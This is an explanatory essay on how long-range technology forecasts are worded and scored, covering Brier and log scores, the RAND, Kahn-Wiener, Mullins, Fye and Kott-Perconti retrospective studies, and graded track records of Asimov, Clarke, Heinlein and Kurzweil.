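# Forecasting Far-Future Technology: Track Record, Limits, and the Use of Era Labels

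## What counts as a long-range forecast, and how one is scored

Long-range forecasting means predicting what will be true ten or more years from now. According to the National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), technology forecasting became a structured discipline after the Second World War, when the US government wanted to know which technologies would matter to its armed forces, and private companies took it up in earnest in the 1960s and 1970s. People who plan cities, schools or weapons have to assume something about the world decades ahead, whether or not they write it down. Many of the forecasts they did write down have now come due, but counting how many were right is difficult because even a single forecast is hard to score.

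One example comes from a 1964 study by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation set up partly to forecast technology for the US Air Force. RAND spent a year sending questionnaires to experts in six fields. *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) presents the results. The science panel expected, among other breakthroughs, a "central data storage facility with wide access", from which people could retrieve general or specialised information. A later collection of old forecasts gives the predicted date as between 1971 and 1991.

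*How feasible is long-range forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019), a review for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, gives this item as an example of a forecast too vague to judge. What we now call the internet grew steadily from the late 1960s, so the decade in which "wide access" arrived depends on whether the phrase means thousands of people, millions or billions. The word "central" makes the forecast even harder to judge. A strict reader could say it never came true, because the internet is a network of separately owned machines with no central store.

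The dates are also easy to misread. Gordon and Helmer worked out the year by which each panellist gave an item an even chance of existing, then printed the median of those years and the quartiles, which mark off the earliest and latest quarter of the answers. For reliable weather forecasts, the median was 1975 and the quartiles were 1972 and 1988. The later collection lists the weather item as "between 1972 and 1988", so 1971 and 1991 are almost certainly quartiles as well. If so, the span shows how much the experts disagreed about the even-chance year, and none of them had to believe that the facility would appear within it. For example, a panellist whose year was 1980 gave a 50% chance that it would come after 1980 or never.

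### Forecasts, scenarios, goals and slogans

For a track record, a forecast is a statement that later events can show to be true or false. Gordon and Helmer used the word more loosely, to mean mapping out possible futures, and used "predicting" for naming a single future.

A scenario is a story about one way things might go. Time's essay *The Futurists* describes how the defence analyst Herman Kahn used scenarios to dramatise several alternative futures. A scenario that doesn't happen can count as a mistake only if its writer also said how likely it was.

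Goals are harder to separate from forecasts, because the people who know a technology best are often the people building it. RAND's space panel agreed closely about events in the next 15 years. Gordon and Helmer attributed this to the firm timetable that the specialists expected to keep, so the panel was to some degree reporting a plan. The weapons panel came closer to separating the two. Its members estimated dates under existing policy, dates under a crash programme, and finally dates that accounted for how likely a crash programme was. They thought a crash programme would at least halve the wait for more than half the weapons, so the final dates were partly forecasts of what governments would decide to pay for.

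Forecasters' wishes can also affect their forecasts. The automation panel rated ten remedies for unemployment by effectiveness, desirability and probability, and the three ratings were closely correlated. Good policies may tend to get adopted, but the panellists may also have found it hard to call a remedy unlikely when they wanted it.

A slogan names no event that could fail to occur, even when it has a date attached. In their sketch of the year 2000, Gordon and Helmer described automation advancing "from many menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Muehlhauser asks which services count as menial, how many count as "many", and what a high-IQ machine is. By contrast, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2019) gave dates up to 2050 for his predictions about self-driving cars, artificial intelligence and space, left the original post unedited, and promised to score himself every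 year.

### Horizon and resolution criteria

The *horizon* of a forecast is the time between when it is made and the date it is about. For the data storage facility, the horizon is seven years using the 1971 date and 27 years using the 1991 date. Disagreement among the RAND experts grew with the horizon, and the gap between the quartiles was on average about as long as the horizon itself. For an event with a median date of 2000, the quartiles would typically fall near 1988 and 2024.

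The horizon also affects how close a forecast must be to count as a success. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018), the study behind the collection mentioned above, allowed an error of 30% of the horizon in either direction. A forecast made in 1990 for the year 2000 succeeds if the event happens between 1997 and 2003, while a thirty-year forecast can be off by nine years either way. If a forecast gave an explicit range, Mullins tested whether the event fell within it. That is sensible when the forecaster meant the range as a window, but the ranges for the RAND items measured disagreement and weren't meant as windows.

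*Resolution criteria* are the rules, fixed in advance, for judging a forecast true or false. A good check on them is the clairvoyance test, which a question passes if someone who knew the whole future could answer it without asking what it meant. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) describes the test and acknowledges that critics could still dispute some of the paper's own wording. Its main question was whether a given country would officially declare that it had nuclear weapons, with at least one verifiable test explosion as evidence. Asking only whether a country had the bomb would have been a different question, because by the paper's account India and Israel had both already detonated a device but neither had declared itself a nuclear power.

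Gordon and Helmer told panellists to count a gradual development as implemented once its effect on society was no longer negligible, but "negligible" is itself vague. They conceded afterwards that many questions, "perhaps even a majority", were ambiguous, and defended some of this on the ground that respondents would not tolerate legal phrasing. The ambiguity affected their results. In the first round of estimates, the median date for popular use of personality-control drugs was 2050. After they reworded the item, the median fell to 2000 in the next round and to 1983 in the one after, a large shift for one item within a single study. The wording can't explain all 67 years of the shift, because the panel's membership also changed between rounds and its members saw a summary of one another's answers.

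One could repair the data storage forecast with wording such as "By the end of 1985, at least 100,000 people who do not work for the operator will have searched a single computer system holding documents on more than one subject." This wording is clumsy, but it settles most arguments about whether the forecast came true. If forecasters cannot find suitable wording, they can name a judge, though the forecast then becomes partly a prediction of what the judge will think. One question on the forecasting site Metaculus was whether either of two groups would produce fairly convincing evidence of a new kind of nuclear reaction by the end of 2018. Two named people were to decide the answer, and three named physicists were to break a tie.

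Even careful criteria can become hard to apply over a long horizon. Mullins had to check forecasts about Yugoslavia and the Soviet Union after both had ceased to exist.

Some people who work on forecasting doubt that accuracy is the right test. The National Research Council considers a forecast successful if it leads to better decisions than people would have made without it. *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting* proposes a related standard, based on how well a forecast separates genuine uncertainty from uncertainty that more work could remove. Planners can reasonably want both, but neither replaces scoring. A confident but wrong forecast can lead to a good decision by luck, and someone deciding how much to trust the next forecast needs to know whether earlier ones were better than guesses.

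### Brier scores, calibration and baselines

Once the wording of a forecast is settled, its score also depends on how confident the forecaster was. A forecaster who claims 90% confidence but is right only half the time has done badly, though the same record would be fine for someone who claimed 50%.

A forecast that states a probability is usually scored with the *Brier score*, (f − x)², where f is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it doesn't. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way. The score for a set of forecasts is the average of their individual scores.

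Squaring the error rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability p but states f, her expected score is p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which is smallest when f equals p. Someone who believes 70% expects a score of 0.21 if she states 70% and 0.30 if she states 100%. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper".

The Brier score barely distinguishes between very small probabilities, which is a problem when scoring forecasts of radical technology. If a supposedly remote event does happen, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance scores 0.980 and one who gave it 0.1% scores 0.998, although the second thought it ten times less likely. Tetlock and colleagues therefore also used a logarithmic score, the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. On that measure the two forecasters score 4.6 and 6.9, and anyone who gave the event zero probability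 gets an infinite penalty.

The RAND dates are hard to score for a different reason. Each is the year by which forecasters gave the event an even chance of happening, so the Brier score at that year is 0.25 whether or not the event happened. We can only check whether about half the events had occurred by their dates.

*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Calibration alone is easy to achieve. For example, anyone who gives a fair coin a 50% chance of heads is well calibrated. A score therefore also needs a *baseline*, a simple method that the forecaster must beat to show skill.

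Suppose twenty countries could each acquire some weapon within 25 years, and two of them do. The "nothing changes" baseline gives every country 0% and scores 0.10. Giving every country the true base rate of 10% scores 0.09. A forecaster who scores 0.10 has therefore shown no skill, even though a constant 50% would score 0.25. Another forecaster gives 50% to four countries, including the two that acquire the weapon, and 0% to the other sixteen. She scores 0.05. Her forecasts and the constant 10% are equally well calibrated, since both match the frequencies exactly, but she scores better because she knew something about which countries were more likely to acquire the weapon.

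The average Brier score splits into these two parts:

(1/N) Σ nₖ(fₖ − oₖ)² + (1/N) Σ nₖoₖ(1 − oₖ)

Here N is the number of forecasts, nₖ is the number of times the forecaster used the probability fₖ, and oₖ is the share of events given that probability that happened. The left-hand sum measures calibration. The right-hand sum, which Tetlock and colleagues call refinement, measures how well the forecaster separated events that would happen from events that would not. In the invented case, both forecasters have a calibration term of zero, so the whole difference between 0.09 and 0.05 comes from refinement.

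A baseline can also be unfairly strong. Nobody in the first year could have known that exactly two countries in twenty would get the weapon, and Tetlock and colleagues make the same point about the base rates in their own study. Old forecasts about technology usually have no good baseline, because nobody recorded what a poll of educated people or a straight line through the earlier data would have predicted at the time. Mullins instead calculated that a random guess at a date would succeed 21% of the time. Muehlhauser, who commissioned Mullins's study, did not find that baseline convincing.

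### What a technology forecast can be about

A claim that a technology is coming may concern its *feasibility* (whether anyone can make it work), its *arrival* (when the first real one appears), its *spread* (how many people use it) or its *effect on society*. Being right about one of these is weak evidence about the others. Mullins counts a forecast that flying cars would exist by 2010 as correct, but a forecast that they would be commonplace by then as wrong.

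The RAND panels dealt with all four, sometimes with care. One item concerned the feasibility, "not necessarily acceptance", of correcting hereditary defects by modifying genes. The drug item, by the end, was plainly about spread, since it required use to be both widespread and socially accepted. Another item concerned an effect, the displacement of 25% of the workforce by the automation of office work and services. The item on the data storage facility mixes arrival with spread, which is largely why it has no single date. Japan's national technology surveys, which began in 1971, have separate questions on when an innovation will be made, when Japanese society will adopt it and how important its impact will be, according to Daye (2018).

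Effects on society are the hardest of the four to score. Scoring the office automation item would require counting the displaced workers and showing that automation, rather than a recession or a change in trade, displaced them. This difficulty may be why the National Research Council's definition of technology forecasting covers invention, timing, performance and rate of diffusion, but not social consequences.

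*Transformative technology*, meaning technology that changes society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, belongs at the far end of this scale. It is defined by its effect, so a checkable forecast of it must specify a measure, such as the growth rate of world output, and a threshold.

People often use an *era label* where they could have made a dated, checkable forecast. An era label is a name for a period that implies one technology, or one break with the past, defines it. Examples are "the atomic age" and "the singularity", a term whose meanings range from runaway self-improvement by machines to a limit on prediction.

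RAND's automation panel made a question checkable by narrowing it. An early questionnaire asked when computing machines would become the most significant intelligence on earth, and at least a quarter of the answers amounted to "never". Gordon and Helmer instead asked about a machine that comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150, then defined comprehending as being able to respond to questions printed in English. The median answer settled at 1990, with quartiles of 1984 and 2000. The new question could be checked, but it was much narrower, since a machine could pass the test and leave society much as it was.

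## Large collections of old forecasts, checked against events

Several researchers have collected old technology forecasts in bulk and checked how many came true. The success rates they report for long-range forecasts run from 14% to 76%, and much of that range comes from different definitions of success. Some researchers counted a forecast as correct if the predicted thing existed by the target date, while others required it to have arrived close to that date.

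### Did the predicted thing appear?

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions that Americans made in those years with what happened later. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. This is a generous standard, since it counts predictions that had not yet fully come true.

Wise found that predictions about the effects of a technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. Accuracy was at best weakly linked to general technical expertise and not linked to expertise in the particular field. Predictions of no change were about as accurate as predictions of change. This doesn't show that "nothing changes" is a poor baseline, because people probably predict that something will stay the same mainly when others expect it to change. The written predictions of no change are therefore likely to be the hard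 cases.

The best-known list comes from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book in which Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener named 100 technical innovations as "very likely" by the end of the century. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright 2002) reported a panel's ratings of these forecasts, and *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser 2016) describes the method. Eight experts independently scored each forecast from 1 to 5. A 1 ("Bingo") meant a remarkable prediction that had materialised, a 2 ("Okay") a good one that had materialised, and a 3 ("Not Yet") something that might still happen. The last two grades were "Oops" and "What?". A forecast counted as accurate if its average score was 2 or lower.

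About 45% of the forecasts passed. The panel gave its highest ratings to cheap high-capacity communication, pervasive business use of computers, satellite broadcasts direct to homes, and the many uses of lasers. It gave its lowest to human hibernation (Kahn and Wiener had listed a short and a long version), nuclear explosives for mining and excavation, and inexpensive ground-based missile defence.

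The cut-off can give odd results. If four panellists choose "Bingo" and four choose "Not Yet", the average is 2 and the forecast passes, although half the panel thinks it hasn't come true. If seven choose "Okay" and one chooses "Not Yet", the average is 2.125 and the forecast fails. The scale combines whether something happened with how impressive the prediction was, so the 45% is only approximate.

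The hit rate is still far below what Kahn and Wiener seem to have expected. They said they were inclined to accept roughly 90–95% of the forecasts on the list. They also gave a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, on which they would have bet at even money, give or take a factor of five. Muehlhauser converts those odds to probabilities between 17% and 83%, which would put every item on the main list above 83%. If they gave each of the 100 a 90% chance and 45 of them happened, their average Brier score would be 0.45, worse than the 0.25 someone would get by saying 50% every time. Kahn and Wiener denied that the book tried to predict any particular aspect of the future, but Muehlhauser finds it most natural to read hundreds of its statements as predictions.

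The forecasts in a later collection did much better. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, took 81 statements about ground warfare in 2020 from works of the 1990s: a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book on the future technology of war, the papers of a US Army planning project, and an adventure novel. Ten senior Army scientists each judged the statements in the fields they knew. A statement counted as true if, by 2020, a complete system in any technologically developed country had passed its tests, was on sale, or was in use, even as an experiment. The scientists could also give partial credit.

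The average score was 0.76. Kott and Perconti also report that 66 of the 81 statements (81%) scored at least 0.5, and that 89% pointed to a line of research that had advanced and was still attracting investment. The 89% figure is a poor measure of accuracy, because a forecast of a weapon for 2020 can count toward it even if nobody has built the weapon.

Kott and Perconti made the test harder to pass by turning hedged statements, of the form "possible if research goes well", into definite predictions. The verdicts also date from 2018 at the latest, but some of the Army project's forecasts were for 2025, so a few technologies that the scientists marked as absent may have arrived on time. Other choices made the test easier, especially dropping any statement too vague to assess.

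### Did it appear near the predicted date?

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) used a stricter test in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, which began as a project for the US Defense Department. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), the team verified 310 forecasts. Each forecast named a year, and the team applied the 30% rule that co-author Mullins used again in the 2018 study.

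Kott and Perconti report that 38–39% of the forecasts with horizons of up to ten years succeeded, but only 14% of those with longer horizons did. They add that Fye's team had removed horizons of more than 20 years as outliers, so the 14% covers forecasts made 11 to 20 years ahead. Fye and colleagues tested nine attributes of a forecast and found that only the horizon and the forecasting method made a statistically significant difference to accuracy.

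Mullins then looked only at long-range forecasts. Open Philanthropy chose 17 documents, covering population, the economy, energy and the environment as well as technology. One only repeated other people's forecasts, and the other 16 yielded 769 forecasts. Of these, 761 were specific enough to assess, and the team could establish what had happened for 435. The statistical tests used 423, because Mullins removed 12 forecasts with extreme errors in their dates. All 12 were failures, so removing them made the results look slightly better.

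Of the 435 forecasts, 152 (35%) succeeded. The rate was 37% for the 128 forecasts about technology and 18% for those about the economy. The success rate did not appear to depend on how far ahead the forecasts looked. Mullins concluded that forecasts at every horizon beat an uninformed guess, and that forecasts at one long horizon were no more accurate than those at another.

This seems to contradict the steep fall that Fye and colleagues found, but the equal success rates are misleading. The allowed error grows with the horizon, so lucky hits become more common too. Mullins modelled a guess by assuming that an event was equally likely to fall in any of 59 years. With an error of 30% allowed either way, a guess about a forecast with a horizon of t years succeeds with probability (1 + 0.6t)/59. That is 12% for a ten-year forecast and 32% for a thirty-year one. The 21% that Mullins used for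 every comparison is the average over horizons from 1 to 36 years, although the study contained no forecast shorter than ten. Averaging the formula over each band of horizons gives a fairer comparison:

| Horizon | Success rate in Mullins's study | Success rate of a random guess |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 34% | 12% |
| 11–20 years | 33% | 17% |
| 21–36 years | 36% | 31% |

The advantage over guessing shrinks from 22 percentage points at ten years to 5 points beyond twenty. These figures are rough, because they rest on the assumption that the horizons were evenly spread within each band and exclude the forecasts that Mullins judged by their own stated range. But they suggest that skill declined at longer horizons, as Fye and colleagues had found.

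Mullins's test also doesn't support the claim that every method beat a guess. Mullins assumed that each method was at least as good as guessing, then checked whether the results were bad enough to reject that assumption. Failing to reject it doesn't show that a method is better than guessing. Expert opinion succeeded in 10 of 58 cases (17%), below the 21% for a guess, yet Mullins listed it among the methods that beat one. In an appendix that repeats the test with the outliers put back, expert opinion has 9 successes in 61, which is significantly worse than guessing at the 5% level. Trend analysis and computer models did far better than 21%, and a properly designed test would almost certainly have shown that they beat guessing.

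Both studies also reported that forecasters put events too early about as often as too late, but this comparison covers only events that have happened. In Mullins's sample, 236 forecasts had an arrival date to compare with the prediction and 187 did not. If someone in 1970 expected a machine by 2000 and it still didn't exist in 2018, the forecast was at least 18 years too early, but it is left out of the average error. Long-range forecasts therefore probably tend to put events too early. The online essay *Futurism's Track Record* gives the same impression from wide reading of old predictions, though without a count.

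### One forecast under two rules

The five studies compare as follows.

| Study | Forecasts | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | American predictions, 1890–1940 | Fulfilled, or in the process | Under half |
| Albright | 100 innovations expected by 2000 | Average panel rating of "Okay" or better | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 technology forecasts | Arrival within 30% of the horizon | 38–39% up to ten years, 14% beyond |
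| Mullins | 435 forecasts, ten or more years ahead | Arrival within 30% of the horizon, or within the stated range | 35% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies for 2020 | A working system exists by 2020 | Average score 0.76 |

A forecast made in 1990 that a technology will arrive in 2020 has a horizon of 30 years. Fye's rule therefore allows an error of nine years, so the technology must arrive between 2011 and 2029. Under Kott and Perconti's rule, it must exist by 2020, no matter how long it has existed.

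If a technology forecast for 2020 arrives in 2005, the forecast fails under Fye's rule, because it was off by 15 years, but passes under Kott and Perconti's. If the technology arrives in 2025, the results are reversed. Both rules are reasonable, because they suit different uses. An army that wants to know which weapons it might face in 2020 loses little if one of them arrives early and remains in use, but the same error could ruin a company deciding when to build a factory.

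Scoring forecasts against a deadline with no earliest date can count a prediction of something that already exists as a success. In 1964, RAND's experts expected soldiers to be using a "lightweight, rocket-type personnel armament" by 1984. Mullins's researchers noted that the bazooka fits this description and dates from 1942. They scored the forecast as a failure with an error of 42 years, though they suspected they had misread what the experts meant. Kott and Perconti's rule would have counted it as a success.

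Mullins's data also show how much the success rate can depend on the scoring rule. Of the 423 forecasts in the statistical tests, 36% came true near the predicted date, but 56% had come true by the time of the study.

The rule can't explain the whole gap between 14% and 76%. Albright's panel also judged forecasts against a deadline, the year 2000, and passed only 45% of them. Kott and Perconti call their result broadly consistent with Albright's, but they compare it with his range across fields, from below 50% to 80%, rather than with his overall figure. The two lists were very different. Kahn and Wiener covered everything from hibernation to home life, while the military writers kept to weapons and equipment. The military forecasts counted as correct if one working system existed anywhere in the world. According to Kott and Perconti, Fye's team judged whether a technology had reached its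 predicted rate of adoption, which is usually a harder test than whether it exists.

The third long-horizon result that Kott and Perconti cite is a set of forecasts about mental health care. In 1981 a group of experts predicted that nine developments would happen within 30 years and that nine others would not. Parente and Anderson-Parente checked the predictions in 2011 and found that 13 of the 18 were right. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about one time in twenty, so this small set of forecasts is modest evidence of skill.

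### Why the success rates teach so little

Muehlhauser's 2019 review for Open Philanthropy found very few lessons in studies of this kind, including those by Albright, Fye's team, and Kott and Perconti. The review lists seven obstacles: vague wording, missing data, no stated confidence, no good baseline, weak incentives, weak evidence about causes, and doubtful relevance to the forecasts people need now. Muehlhauser advised against drawing major conclusions even from the study he had commissioned from Mullins.

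Vague wording affects all of these collections. Mullins's researchers could judge only 22% of their forecasts without interpretation, and 41% required at least a moderate amount. To keep their readings consistent, they used a fixed dictionary in which "several" means 4 to 10 and "significant" means more than 15%, but a writer in 1967 may have meant something else by "significant". Kott and Perconti's scientists had no such dictionary and, according to the paper, may have filled in missing details in different ways.

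Even a precise forecast can be hard to check when data are missing. One document from 1980 predicted that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000. Mullins's researchers found two sources, neither with a figure for 2000, and had to extrapolate. They left more than 300 forecasts unresolved, though they had judged them specific enough to assess. Including those might change the 35% success rate considerably, since events that leave good records may also be easier to predict.

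None of the studies scored probabilities. Mullins treated "will", "should", "likely", "probably" and any stated probability of 60% or more as the same unqualified prediction. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who always said 60% would therefore be marked wrong four times in ten. Kott and Perconti took more statements from the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon than from anyone else. He had discussed his uncertainty at length, but they acknowledge that they had to ignore it.

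Without a baseline, nobody can tell a skilled forecaster from one who picked easy questions. Mullins's collection, for example, includes the easy forecast that most of the world's population would still be Asian in 2000. Albright had no baseline, and neither did Kott and Perconti. Wise at least compared experts with non-experts, and the small difference between them is one of the more informative results in this literature.

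Forecasters had weak incentives to be accurate because hardly anyone expected forecasts to be checked. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with the most prominent exercises ever scored them. Hines (2009), in *How Accurate Are Your Forecasts?*, gives a practitioner's explanation. Clients act on a forecast soon after they get it and have little reason to care about its accuracy by the time it can be checked. Many forecasts also belong to the client and never become public.

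Hines later reviewed 107 forecasts for 2025 from a 1997 book that he had helped the futurist Joseph Coates write, and his ratings show why outsiders should do the scoring. One forecast was that energy use per person in advanced nations would fall to 66% of its 1990 level. Hines rated it "on track" even though he wrote that, if present trends continued, it would not happen by 2025. The next forecast was that energy use per person in the rest of the world would reach 160% of its 1990 level. He rated that "on track" too, this time because present trends would take it there.

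The target year has now passed, but the checks published since then have been informal. Washingtonian's *In 1994, the World Future Society Predicted Life in 2025* (2025) revisits an earlier report by Coates. It describes wistfully the world he had imagined, where people get along better and automation gives them much more time to relax, and suggests that this world might come in another 30 years. These are predictions about the effects of technology, the kind Wise had found to be weaker. New Space Economy's 2026 article reviews the Defense Department results again without scoring any new forecasts.

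The relevance of old forecasts depends on what a reader wants to know. Americans writing in 1890 had no computers and little organised research to extrapolate from, and forecasts of weapons concern products that governments may buy regardless of market demand. Muehlhauser thinks the psychologist Philip Tetlock's long-running study of experts' probability forecasts comes closest to avoiding these problems.

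These obstacles distort overall success rates more than they distort comparisons within a single study. If a panel applies the same lenient rule to forecasts about computers and aircraft, the leniency should raise both scores.

### Technologies that nobody forecast

All of these studies start from a list of forecasts and count how many came true, so they don't measure how many of the technologies that did arrive had been forecast. Kott and Perconti call this perhaps a far more profound limitation than the difficulty of judging the forecasts they studied. The omission is serious for an army, since an unforeseen weapon could do more harm than one it expected but never met.

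A success rate doesn't account for technologies that the forecaster failed to mention. Suppose a forecaster names ten technologies and nine of them arrive, along with 90 others that she never mentioned. Her success rate is 90%, but she foresaw only 9 of the 99 technologies that arrived. She could even raise her rate by dropping her riskier predictions.

Counting the technologies that forecasters missed is hard. One reader of *Futurism's Track Record* said that futurists had failed to predict home computers, the web and antibiotics. Another replied that Murray Leinster's 1946 story "A Logic Named Joe" had described networked home computers and something like a search engine. A third pointed out that pulp magazines printed so much varied science fiction that a match can be found for almost any invention. A fair count would need a list of important technologies drawn up by someone who hadn't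 read the forecasts, and a fixed set of forecasters to search. For *The Year 2000*, one could simply ask historians for the 100 most important innovations between 1967 and 2000 and see how many appear in Kahn and Wiener's list.

### The lead of computing and sensing

In three studies, forecasts about computers were more accurate than those in other fields. In his abstract for Bell Labs, Albright sorts the 100 innovations into nine fields, including transport, health, materials, defence and aerospace. Forecasts about computers and communication were about 80% correct, while no other field exceeded about 50%. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers and about autonomous or robotic machines were more accurate than the rest, but reported that nothing in their data explained the difference.

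Kott and Perconti found a similar gap in military technology. The 38 statements about information technologies scored an average of 0.87, and the 43 about physical technologies averaged 0.65. A difference this large would arise by chance less than one time in 200 if a score of 0.5 counts as a pass, and about one time in 30 if it doesn't. By category, the average was 0.95 for sensing and information collection, 0.94 for cyber and electronic warfare, and 0.81 for command and control. It was between 0.66 and 0.75 for vehicles, protection and longer-range weapons, and 0.50 for weapons that fire at visible targets.

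Two pairs of incompatible forecasts in the list make the physical technologies look slightly worse than they should. One pair forecasts both that aircraft will carry lasers able to destroy other aircraft and that no ground or air platform will have laser weapons. The other pair is about electromagnetic guns. But even if all four forecasts had scored zero, leaving them out would raise the physical average only to about 0.72, well below 0.87.

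Albright attributes computing's lead to trends already visible in 1967. Computers and communication equipment were getting steadily more capable and cheaper, so a forecaster could assume that this would continue and ask what people would do with the results. Falling costs also let more people experiment and contribute improvements, which kept the trend going. Forecasting pervasive business use of computers required little more than this reasoning, while forecasters of human hibernation had no comparable trend to work from.

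The explanation is plausible, but Albright arrived at it after seeing the scores, and there are others. The computing forecasts may have been easier to fulfill. Kahn and Wiener's communication item allowed for "satellites, lasers, and light pipes", so any of several inventions could have made it true, while hibernation for months or years is a single, very difficult feat. New sensors and programs may also take less time and money to test than new guns or vehicles, which would improve the scores of information technology forecasts under any rule with a deadline.

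If Albright is right, forecasters who extrapolate measured trends should do better in other fields too, and Mullins's study appears to support this. Forecasts from quantitative trend analysis succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 38% for computer models, 30% for scenarios and 16% for expert opinion. The lead was statistically significant over expert opinion and scenarios, but not over models.

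However, this evidence comes from very few documents. All but one of the expert forecasts seem to come from RAND's 1964 report, so the 16% almost entirely reflects that report's accuracy. The quantitative forecasts come from three documents. One of them, NASA's *Outlook for Space*, got 19 of its 28 forecasts right, which was half of all the quantitative successes. Without it, the quantitative forecasts succeeded 37% of the time, about the same as the models. NASA's forecasts also needed more interpretation than most, and 79% of them needed a moderate amount. A third document, on world agriculture, also used trends and got 2 of its 10 forecasts right.

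The Defense Department work offers stronger evidence on this point because it drew on many more documents. Fye and colleagues found quantitative methods more accurate than qualitative ones. New Space Economy reports that a 2012 extension, with 1,055 verified forecasts from a search of 300 documents, again found numerical trends more accurate than opinion, though many of those forecasts had short horizons.

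Fye and colleagues also proposed that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, and quantitative methods are best at predicting when. Mullins's figures don't support this for long-term forecasts. By the time of the study, 33% of the events that experts predicted had happened, compared with 67% of those predicted from quantitative trends.

In all these collections, the forecasters chose their own methods and subjects. People extrapolate trends in subjects for which someone has kept figures, and those may be the subjects that change most smoothly. To separate the effect of the method from that of the subject, a researcher would have to apply several methods to the same questions, using only the data available at the time.

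## The records of individual futurists

Large collections of forecasts pool many forecasters, so their averages could hide a few people who were good at predicting decades ahead. Scoring people individually might reveal them, but the best-known futurists may be well known only because something they predicted came true. The economist Tyler Cowen challenged anyone making claims about the distant future to ask how good past thinkers were at prediction, without selecting those who became famous for getting big things right.

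### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

*The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (Karnofsky, 2022) reports on the predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" science fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, had a stake in the result because he had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century for humanity. He asked the research firm Arb Research to score the predictions, and Arb excluded the writers' fiction.

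Arb gathered 475 files covering about a third of the three men's nonfiction, and pulled out every prediction it could find. Contractors then marked each one as correct, incorrect, or "ambiguous or near miss". These are the results for predictions at least 30 years ahead:

| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous or near miss | Share correct, ignoring the ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% |
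| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% |

Most of the predictions had no date, so Arb generally gave them the average horizon of the same writer's dated predictions.

All three writers did better at predicting technology's capabilities than its effects on the economy and culture. Their combined scores were 51% for capabilities and 35% for effects, which fits Wise's finding about American predictions from before 1940.

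Arb also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 to 5. Heinlein got only 1 of his 17 difficult predictions (those rated 4 or 5) right, while Asimov got 10 of 21 and Clarke 14 of 24. On the easier predictions, their success rates were similar, at 42% for Asimov and Heinlein and 45% for Clarke. Oddly, Asimov and Clarke did better on the difficult predictions than on the easier ones. Knowing the outcomes may have influenced the difficulty ratings, since the top grade was "prescient, no trend to go off", and people usually call a prediction prescient only after it has come true.

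Only 25 of the 458 predictions were difficult, dated and purely about technology. Of these, 11 were right, 7 were wrong and 7 were ambiguous.

Karnofsky found Asimov quite impressive, Clarke solid and Heinlein unserious. His overall verdict was that the record looks "fine".

### Kurzweil's marks from five sets of graders

Dan Luu, a technology blogger, reached nearly the opposite conclusion in the same year. Luu graded predictions by people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, judging them strictly as written. Only three people had made enough checkable predictions to get a percentage score. The inventor Ray Kurzweil scored 7% (4 of 59), the physicist Michio Kaku 3%, and Patrick Dixon, who wrote the 1998 book *Futurewise*, 10%. Alvin Toffler and John Naisbitt were mostly too vague to score, and most of Gerard O'Neill's predictions were for 2081. Luu was the only judge, and Kaku's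 score comes from roughly the first half of one book.

Kurzweil is the only person whom both Luu and Karnofsky discuss, and several other people have graded his predictions too. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described life in 2009 and 2019 in detail. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil counted 147 predictions for 2009 and judged 115 entirely correct. He called another 12 "essentially correct", meaning they would come true within a few years, which brought his total to 86%.

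In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Stuart Armstrong (2013) asked volunteers to grade Kurzweil's predictions. He split the predictions into 172 statements, and nine people recruited from the online forums LessWrong and Reddit made 531 assessments on a five-point scale from "true" to "false". Armstrong allowed the predictions until 2011 to come true and told the graders not to penalise trivial ones, but also not to give ambiguous ones the benefit of the doubt. A second group, from a volunteering site called Youtopia, graded more harshly. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise for Kurzweil's 2019 predictions, with 34 volunteers and 105 statements.

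| Grader | What they graded | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 predictions for 2009 | 86% correct or essentially correct |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 statements for 2009 | 42% of assessments true or weakly true, 46% false or weakly false |
| Youtopia volunteers | 171 of the same statements | 30% true or weakly true, 57% false or weakly false |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 105 statements for 2019 | 12% of assessments true, 52% false |
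| Luu | 59 predictions for dates up to 2019 | 7% correct |

Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but very poor at assessing himself. The judgment about his self-assessment is secure, since no outside group's score came near the 86% he gave himself. Calling him an acceptable forecaster depends on Armstrong's view that even 30% is well above chance, but nobody has worked out what chance would be for predictions like these.

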